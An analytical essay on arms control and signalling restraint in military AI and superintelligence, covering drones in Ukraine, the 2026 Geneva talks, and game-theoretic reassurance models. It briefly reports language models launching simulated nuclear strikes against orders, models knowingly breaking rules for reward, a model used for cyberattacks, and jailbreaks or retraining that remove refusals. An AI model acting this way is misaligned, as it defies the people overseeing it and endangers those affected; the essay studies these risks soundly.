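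Moscow has continued to present itself as the side that wants limits. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, said it regretted that nobody had taken up the Russian offer (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). The American ambassador to NATO said that same month that a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026), but this statement, like the other two, required no sacrifice from the speaker.

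On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. They also repeated the line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed those words in 1985, and Russia and four other nuclear powers affirmed them in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

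The one small sign of movement was that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. But Trump told Fox News that morning that China had offered to stop its buildup if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which suggests that Beijing has not dropped the demand.

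## What limits on military AI could reveal

Most of the weapons in the Soviet cases were large objects that satellites could count, whereas military AI is mostly software. It steers drones, searches for flaws in an enemy's computers and suggests targets to commanders. Giving up some of it would show peaceful intent under the same conditions as giving up tanks. It would have to be something that an aggressor would badly need and a peaceful state could do without, and other states would need some way to verify that it was gone.

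### Whether AI favors attack or defense

In Ukraine's ground war, drones have mostly helped whichever side is defending. They can see vehicles gathering for an attack, while defenders can stay in trenches and cellars. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated the same year that Russian troops near Kharkiv were advancing about 50 meters a day, more slowly than the British and French on the Somme in 1916.

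AI plays a smaller part in this, mainly by guiding the drone over the last stretch of its flight, where jamming tends to cut the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a crew needs for one hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two. If a drone costs $500, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to under $700, a large saving for a defender facing tanks that cost millions.

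Attackers can use the same guidance, though. Early in 2025, Russian drones controlled through fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, made the supply road to Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region nearly impassable. Russia then retook most of the area within weeks. Those drones had human pilots, but software that can guide drones despite jamming would serve the same purpose without the cable.

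Drones also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and wrecked bombers as far away as Siberia. Ukraine was defending itself, but the method would work just as well for an aggressor. Jervis's two questions about the offense-defense balance thus seem to have opposite answers for drones, because taking territory has become harder while a surprise attack on aircraft parked in the open has become cheaper.

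In cyber operations the advantage may change hands as the technology improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that greater investment on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
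|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

These numbers assume that defenders repair whatever they find, but hospitals and power companies often run old software for years.

AI was already doing both jobs by 2025. In a contest that the American defense research agency DARPA finished that August, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. In November, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing most of the work, and had broken into a few. Neither result shows where the two sides are in the table, and better models move both at once.

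Targeting software mostly saves time and staff. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven system could do with about 20 people what had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Faster targeting would help both a defender trying to break up an invasion and an invader trying to destroy air defenses on the first night. The software's most dangerous use would be against nuclear forces. If it could find mobile missiles in satellite images or submarines in ocean noise, it would count as an offensive nuclear capability because it would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

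A promise to limit "military AI" in general does not clearly signal a state's intent, because the sacrifice depends on which systems it gives up. Giving up autonomous drones on a defended front might be a greater sacrifice for a peaceful state than for an aggressor, while giving up a program for tracking submarines would be a large sacrifice for an aggressor.

### Why restraint in software is hard to see

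The image recognition that keeps a drone locked on a tank can also keep an interceptor locked on an incoming drone, so a state that buys it could be planning to attack or to defend. Observers cannot learn much from a drone's body, camera or chip, because a software update may let a drone that needed a pilot's approval strike without it.

Software is also easy to copy, which makes its destruction hard to verify. The INF Treaty required the superpowers to crush or burn their missiles, which destroyed them permanently, but a state that deletes a program in front of inspectors may have kept another copy on a storage device the size of a fingernail. Much of the relevant software also has ordinary civilian uses in farming, delivery and photography, which puts most of military AI in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

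Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with AI, where no physical measurement shows what a system will do. Researchers are trying to read the workings of neural networks directly, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

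Even a drone's wreckage on a battlefield proves little about whether the drone or its pilot chose the target. If the drone hit its target after losing its radio link, it might have chosen the target itself, or a pilot might have chosen it seconds before the link was lost. The definitions now under discussion in Geneva would treat these two cases very differently.

The speed of an update also makes cheating harder to deter. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, spies had to catch more cheaters as a year of secret work became more likely to produce the weapons. With the same figures, once that chance passes about 22 percent, even catching every unfinished effort would not deter cheating, because the cheater finishes first too often. Switching on autonomy that a state has already tested is close to certain to work, so cheating would be unattractive only if the weapons were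 worth no more than about 1.1 to the cheater, compared with the 5 assumed in the example.

Autonomy is worth far more to a state with a million drones than to one with a few hundred, so the number of machines matters even when nobody can inspect their software. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington institute, suggested in 2022 that agreements might restrict features others can see, such as a system's size, range or payload. Such agreements would limit how much harm the software could do without controlling what it does.

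### Four candidate limits

Four limits come up often in discussions of military AI, and they differ a good deal in what an observer could learn from them:

| Limit | What a greedy state would lose | What a security seeker would risk | Whether others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | A way to clear and hold ground with few soldiers | A cheap defense against infantry | Barely, unless states keep and share records of strikes |
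| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Possibly, retaliation after its leaders are dead | No |
| Caps on drone numbers | Massed attacks, until it could rebuild | The weapon holding its front line | Poorly for small drones, better for large ones |
| Limits on military computing | The strongest AI for hacking, planning and weapons design | Falling behind a cheat, and some civilian growth | Buildings and chips yes, their use only with new technology |

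A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let an aggressor use autonomous weapons against tanks, aircraft and radars, and piloted drones against soldiers. It might hinder an aggressor that had too few troops to occupy hostile cities and planned to rely on the banned weapons instead. But it would also take a means of defense from countries that fear a larger army. Antipersonnel mines, the simplest weapons that kill people without anyone choosing the moment, are a precedent. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans these mines, and hardly anyone took this as a sign that they planned to invade Russia.

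In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. A state would record the data behind every strike, including video and who ordered it, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of each record with an international body. If the state were later accused of letting a machine decide, it could produce the record, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had altered it since. This could clear an honest state of a particular charge, but it could not show that the same drones would wait for human approval in future strikes. A state at war would also be very reluctant to hand over the video.

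Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches is the easiest limit to accept, so accepting it reveals the least about a state's intent. Even a leader planning a first strike wants to decide when to launch. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in the first experiment escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. An aggressor has as much reason as any other state to keep such models from launching weapons on their own.

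A government would be most likely to want automatic nuclear launch if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders in that event, though it still relied on a human crew. A refusal to give up such a system would suggest fear more than greed. A pledge against automatic launch therefore doesn't show whether a government's intentions are aggressive, but it is still worth having because a machine's mistake could kill millions whatever those intentions are.

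Caps on drones, like equal cuts to armies, can help an attacker. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 because it was short of soldiers and shells, so a low cap would have endangered it more than Russia. An aggressor could also keep civilian factories ready to make drones and exceed the cap within months. Limits on large, long-range drones are more promising because these drones need launch equipment, storage and engines that intelligence agencies can trace, and a state defending its own trenches needs them less. But Ukraine uses them to hit Russian refineries and air bases, so a security seeker that accepted such limits would still give up a useful weapon.

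Military computing is the only one of the four with a physical bottleneck. Training the largest models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories and run in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not whether the chips inside are designing a drug or a cyberattack. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips could occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of its work against the snapshots. That would expose some commercial and military secrets, though fewer than letting inspectors read everything.

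A limit on computing would change little along most of the front in Ukraine, since drone guidance runs on small, cheap chips. It would matter more for cyber operations and for stronger future systems. It is harder to say whether a state that expects such systems to give it a decisive lead could prove its restraint, and the stakes are much higher.

A narrower rule on drones might reveal more about a state's intentions than any of these limits. It would allow states to use autonomous targeting only over their own internationally recognized territory. Defenders would keep most of what they need, but invaders would lose autonomous targeting in the territory they were attacking. The rule would still be hard to verify, because software updates could change what a drone does and its wreckage might not show whether it had been targeting autonomously. A country fighting to recover occupied land would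 also depend on others recognizing that land as its own. Even so, a state that refused this rule would find it harder to explain its refusal as caution.

### Pledges on military AI

Governments have so far preferred to promise responsible use of military AI rather than accept limits on it. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries eventually endorsed it. Endorsing countries say they should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An aggressor also wants weapons that work, so it could endorse the declaration and give up almost nothing. The first version also said that humans should control every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed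 in November 2023 left this out.

The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Later summits trace a decline in great-power support:

| Summit | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action", more specific | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
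| A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of principles, with 35 of 85 countries signing | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is binding. The last line of the table is weak evidence that two great powers are preparing for an AI war, because the promise they declined to make would have constrained neither of them. Making it would have provided little evidence of good intent, so we can infer little from their refusal.

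The Seoul blueprint included the sentence on nuclear weapons that Washington had removed from its own declaration, but China didn't join. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked on this for some time, and China had been reluctant to discuss the subject, so its agreement was a mildly encouraging sign that it was willing to talk. The statement set up no inspections and didn't define control, so it is unclear whether a person who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would count as being in control.

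The two governments had held one official meeting on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place to work out what the Lima sentence requires.

### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

The longest-running talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each CCW protocol covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

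In 2023 the parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (quoted in a United Nations meeting report, 2025). The group's resulting *Rolling text* (2025) covers a weapon combined with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

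The fullest account of that report and what followed is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents. The report excludes weapons whose users choose the specific target and time of attack. It calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on target types and on where and how long a system operates, and a way to deactivate it where feasible. It also says that responsibility can't pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior nobody can predict, but the report included neither.

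Support for the next step had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The conference then had several competing plans for the group's next mandate:

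| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

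In its working paper of November 4, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

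The conference opened on November 16. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the wording changed through the final night. Schialer's plan to negotiate a protocol had clear majority support early in the week. By Friday night its supporters had retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the text contained neither and used "elaborate" instead.

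The mandate adopted on November 21 gives the experts until 2028 to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They will meet from March 1 to 5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and for ten more days in 2028. They must consider whether the law needs further development and recommend in their report a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the report requires consensus, the states that blocked the word "negotiate" can also block that recommendation.

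The new mandate is still a step beyond the old one because it covers the instrument itself, not just its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold thinks serious supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would then probably stay out.

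### What the votes say about intent

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. Jurist describes the same 98 as states supporting an instrument or open to negotiating one, which is a slightly weaker claim. Neither description is enough to sort the world into 98 peaceful states and a few dangerous ones.

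Most of the 98 have no advanced autonomous weapons and little prospect of building them soon, so a treaty would restrict other countries' armies. A small state that hoped to attack its neighbor would want that as much as any other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 percent of security-seeking states in this position would support a treaty, and 90 percent of greedy ones would too. Support would then raise an observer's trust in such a state from 33 percent to about 35 percent.

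The consensus rule makes support for a binding treaty an even weaker signal of intent. Any government could speak up for one in Geneva knowing that Russia would probably block it, much as Washington once proposed inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. Some supporters were surely sincere, and Austria and its partners worked hard for a deadline that would have tested everyone, but the votes don't distinguish the sincere supporters from the others.

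Opposition is nearly as hard to interpret. The United States leads in much of this technology and has fewer potential soldiers than China, so even a purely defensive American government might want to keep its options open. It might also expect a treaty to bind only honest states, because others could easily cheat with a software update. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides are adding autonomy to their drones. Its invasion of Ukraine is already ample evidence of greed, so its objection to the choice of a verb in Geneva adds almost no further evidence. If 80 percent of security-seeking states with a technical lead would oppose a treaty, and 95 percent of greedy ones would, opposition lowers the probability that such a state is security-seeking from 33 percent to 30 percent.

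American policy has also changed from one administration to the next. In 2023 the United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, a milder text that asked the secretary-general for a report. A rival that took that vote as proof of lasting restraint would have been proved wrong three years later.

China's abstention fits almost any theory of its aims. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once they have started. Few generals in any country would want such weapons, so a ban based on that definition would resemble the limit on weapons nobody wanted and would leave trust unchanged.

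States would reveal more if the talks produced a protocol and they had to decide whether to join. A state that already had large numbers of autonomous weapons would give something up by accepting rules that took some of them out of service and by opening its strike records. If 60 percent of security-seeking states would do both and only 15 percent of greedy ones, trust would double, from 33 to 67 percent. The CCW's best-known success, its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, has 111 parties but offers little guidance here, because it banned a weapon that no army had yet come to depend on.

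### Attempts to list costly AI signals

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET made an early attempt to work out what a credible signal would look like in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They took the four kinds of cost that Quek had distinguished and looked for examples of each in AI:

| Kind of cost | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
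| Sunk cost | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Continuing verification, accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | Investment in AI models whose workings people can understand |

They applied the list to military AI, to democratic governments' commitments on rights and privacy, and to companies releasing language models. They also warned that signals can be inadvertent, and that companies' actions may signal something their government never intended. This problem matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because private firms build most of the leading systems and a foreign government may not know which of them speaks for the state.

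The list is useful, but its main test is whether a signal is expensive. A testing range may cost billions and still reveal nothing about a state's aims, because an aggressor also wants to know that its drones won't attack its own troops. Understandable models have the same drawback, since an aggressor would want them too. Votes can constrain a government only if someone will punish it for reversing them, and the American vote of 2023 doesn't seem to have been much of a constraint in 2026. Chip accounting is the best candidate on the list, since a state secretly building a large military AI project would have more to hide than one that wasn't.

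Much of the work since then has focused on that last possibility. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Using several overlapping methods would make cheating riskier even if each was imperfect. But Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. The methods also cover only systems that use thousands of advanced chips, so they would miss the drones.

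Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, the exchanges of information that Cold War rivals used to avoid accidents. Even a greedy state doesn't want an accidental war, so these measures could be worthwhile between states of any type, but taking part in them would reveal little about a state's aims. Fujimoto and Benz also want AI researchers to take a leading part in developing the tools that inspectors lack. Until such tools exist, other states will struggle to distinguish a government that sincerely limits its military AI from one that only pretends to.

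## Can a state that expects a decisive AI lead prove its restraint?

Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Researchers call AI far beyond human ability superintelligence. A country that had it well before anyone else might be able to disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces, and keep them disarmed. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage.

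Nobody knows whether a decisive AI lead is possible, but a government that expects a rival to gain one may decide to attack while it still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could lower that risk by proving that it would not use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States would keep the capability, whereas most arms control takes weapons away.

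Public statements by prominent Americans have given rivals reason to worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rivals may also hold the US government responsible for what private firms build. When AlphaGo, a program built by a Google company, surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

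### The model

Patell and Guest model a leader and a rival. The leader knows whether it is security-seeking or greedy and sends a signal. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival. Before counting the cost of the signal, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Security-seeking leader | Greedy leader | Rival |
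|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| The rival waits and the leader dominates | 0 | *V*<sub>D</sub> | −*V*<sub>B</sub> |
| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domination is worse for the rival than war, so *V*<sub>B</sub> is larger than *c*. A rival that was sure it faced a greedy leader would therefore attack.

Reassurance is harder here than in most arms control for two reasons. First, power will shift. A leader's good behavior while others can still punish it is weak evidence of what it will do when they can't. Rising powers usually pose this problem, but here it is more extreme. Second, the leader's intentions may change. New officials may take over, or the same officials may develop ambitions they never had when domination was out of reach.

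### Why expensive gestures fail

Suppose a security-seeking leader values peace at 5, and a greedy leader, who expects to dominate its rival later, values it at 50. Both value war at −20. The security-seeking leader would accept a loss of up to 25 to avoid war, and the greedy leader would accept up to 70.

If the leader spends 10 on a gesture of goodwill, the rival learns nothing, because a greedy leader and a restrained one would both spend that much. Spending 40 would be evidence of greed, because only a greedy leader would do it. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help either if the leader must make them regardless of how it uses its power.

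In Kydd's game, restraint could distinguish greedy states from peaceful ones because greedy states gave up more by showing it. The leader could send a similar signal by passing up something it could take now. Suppose its existing AI lets it seize a weak neighbor's territory, but doing so would provoke the rival to attack. A security-seeking leader doesn't want the territory, so it loses nothing by leaving it alone. A greedy leader would take the territory if it were worth more than 70, and would otherwise wait for the larger prize.

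Few present opportunities are worth more than future domination, so even this signal will usually be weak. It is stronger if the leader doubts that it will gain a decisive advantage. A greedy leader that sees only a one-in-five chance of one values peace at 14 (a fifth of 50 plus four-fifths of 5). It would seize any territory worth more than 34, so restraint would reveal more about the leader's intent.

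### Penalties and changing intentions

A penalty that the leader incurs only if it dominates its rival can reassure the rival even when a gesture can't. In the example, a greedy leader gets 5 if it holds back, the same as a security-seeking one, and 50 if it dominates, so a penalty of more than 45 would make it hold back. Both types would accept such a penalty to avoid war, so the rival still wouldn't know which type it faced, but it could safely wait.

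Patell and Guest find one exception, in which accepting the penalty does reveal the leader's type. A greedy leader might be so afraid of letting its lead go unused that it would rather fight at once. With these figures, the penalty would then have to be at least 70. In the model, only greedy leaders have this fear, which seems too simple. A security-seeking leader might also dominate its rivals because it feared they would catch up.

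Changing intentions set a further limit. Let *p* be the probability that a leader that is security-seeking today turns greedy before it gains its advantage. Even a rival that is certain of the leader's present intentions will wait only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 200 from domination, it can tolerate a 10 percent chance of being dominated. If the leading state has a 5 percent chance of becoming greedy each year, the cumulative risk passes that level during the third year. This calculation applies when the rival is relying on the leading state's character. A penalty big enough to stop a greedy state would also stop one that became greedy later, unless it came to want domination enough to accept the penalty.

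Uncertainty about the technology makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would use it. The overall danger is 15 percent, above the 10 percent the rival can tolerate. If the United States reduces the chance of use to 30 percent, the danger falls to 9 percent and the rival waits. If the rival were sure that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the United States would have to reduce the chance of use to 10 percent.

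### Promises and deposits

The easiest penalty to arrange is damage to the leading state's reputation. The president could promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could make the promise harder to break by tightening its control over war and covert action. This needs no new technology, but the law would need careful drafting, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

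Concern for reputation also restrains a state least when its rivals most need reassurance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a country that had just disarmed them. Patell and Guest cite Takei's survey experiment as evidence that reputation can make assurances credible, but the experiment measured only the damage from breaking a promise. New rules can even alarm a rival. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of AI-designed weapons, other states might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

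An escrow would make the penalty material, because a third party would hold American assets that the United States would lose if it broke its word. AI chips are a promising candidate because the United States could keep them in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than domination, which would be hard to arrange. It might also lose value relative to the economy. Assets worth a tenth of the American economy today would be worth a hundredth of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. If the agreement set a date for returning the deposit, a greedy leader could wait until then. A country able to disarm a nuclear power might also be able to take its chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at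 the same time. Remote computing already works, but the rest of the arrangement has almost no precedent.

### Rules inside models and chips

AI developers publish model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. A specification could require the model to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has promised to do in the United Nations Charter. This requirement might be only another public promise, but in its strongest form it would make every American system refuse to help dominate another country, whoever gave the order.

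The strong version requires models that reliably obey the rules they are trained to follow, and developers can't yet produce them. Users keep finding ways to get models to do forbidden things, and Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from August 2026 as evidence that some models knowingly break rules to get reward. The rival would also have to confirm that the model it inspected was the one in use. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

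Even a model that always followed a rule against designing weapons could help with general research that led to them, or help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider making each generation of models pass the rule on to the next, but warn that this would make the rule hard to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

Rules built into chips would be harder to remove. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would report on what the chip was doing or block forbidden computations. The rules could change only if all or most of the participating countries signed the update with cryptographic keys, so no new president could cancel them alone. A country with its own chip factories could still escape the rules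 gradually by making unrestricted chips, but its rivals would have time to react.

The countries involved would need supervised factories, a registry of powerful chips and a mechanism whose design nobody had secretly weakened. They would also have to track older chips that lack the mechanism. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, a state that slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught, and a 95 percent chance with 3,000. But smuggling out a powerful model might take only one doctored device, which this sampling would almost certainly miss.

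Open-source projects already supply some of the parts, but the full technology may be several years away. Countries would also disagree about what the chips should guarantee. A leader would prefer to promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, because it could then keep most of its lead. Checking that promise might mean monitoring all of its research, since nobody can list in advance the inventions that would undermine a deterrent. Countries that are behind would prefer to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping computing power, sharing the best models or giving each bloc a veto over large training runs. They have reason to insist on this early, while they still have bargaining power.

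### Making domination impossible

The most ambitious remedies would prevent the leader from striking first. Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival was sure that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements. The weapons would also have to be impossible to fool, because the leader might fake an attack to unlock them and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked.

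A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to track its own location. The United States already puts electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government.

Another possibility is a switch that would cut power to military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. The automatic return of sanctions in the 2015 Iran agreement worked a little like this, but it left weeks for diplomacy. A switch that acted within seconds could disarm the United States if the sensors made a mistake or an enemy fooled them. As of 2026 these ideas are more thought experiments than programs, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

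They suggest combining several weaker measures instead. That could be enough to reassure a rival that was only moderately worried. It would help less if the leading state became so powerful that it no longer cared about reputation, deposits or inspections, because all the measures would then weaken at once.

### Limiting the capability itself

If no state builds superintelligence, no state has to prove that it would use it well. This avoids both difficulties that Patell and Guest raise, because the shift in power never happens and a change of intentions does less damage.

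Agreeing to such a limit could also reveal more about a leader's intent than a promise of restraint would, depending on what would happen if the leader refused. In the example above, if the rival would attack a leader that refused, both a greedy leader and a security-seeking one would agree, because 5 is better than −20. If the leader could refuse without risking war, a greedy leader would give up 45 by agreeing and a security-seeking one would give up nothing. An offer to accept the limit is therefore most convincing when nobody can threaten the leader.

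Katzke and Futerman argue that states should want a limit even if they care only about their own survival. They start from the assumption behind calls for an American race to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack before the project is finished. The winner would also risk losing control of a system stronger than any army, and a race would leave it little time to learn how to prevent that. Even a controlled system would give a few officials or executives overwhelming power at home. The leading state's intentions could then change, because the people in charge at the end might not be the ones who made its promises.

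These dangers, they argue, make a race a trust dilemma like Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each state will hold back if it expects the other to. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 and a mutual race a value of 1. The paper's table appears to swap the other two values, but the argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those values, restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least 11 percent likely to hold back, so even fairly poor inspections would be enough.

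The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it is 8, each state needs to be 33 percent confident that the other will show restraint. If it is 12, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so no amount of confidence is enough and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND study, as described in RAND's newsletter, found that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, but that cooperation was possible if the risks outweighed the gains from being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

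Katzke and Futerman also think superintelligence would be easier to limit than military AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that technologies are hard to limit when they look civilian and are widely used, as is the case with most military AI. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. It would also be separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces until it succeeded, so inspectors would learn few other secrets.

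That seems too optimistic about the largest data centers, which also train and run commercial models. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that visible signs alone could distinguish authorized from unauthorized work. Brundage suggests requiring states to account for most of their computing power, so that little remains for a hidden project. Better algorithms would slowly undermine this accounting by reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs.

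### What the models say about a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a self-interested state to stop racing. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses puts safety first and always avoids disaster if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it does. A state will pause if its rival also pauses and

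*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) *q* − 1

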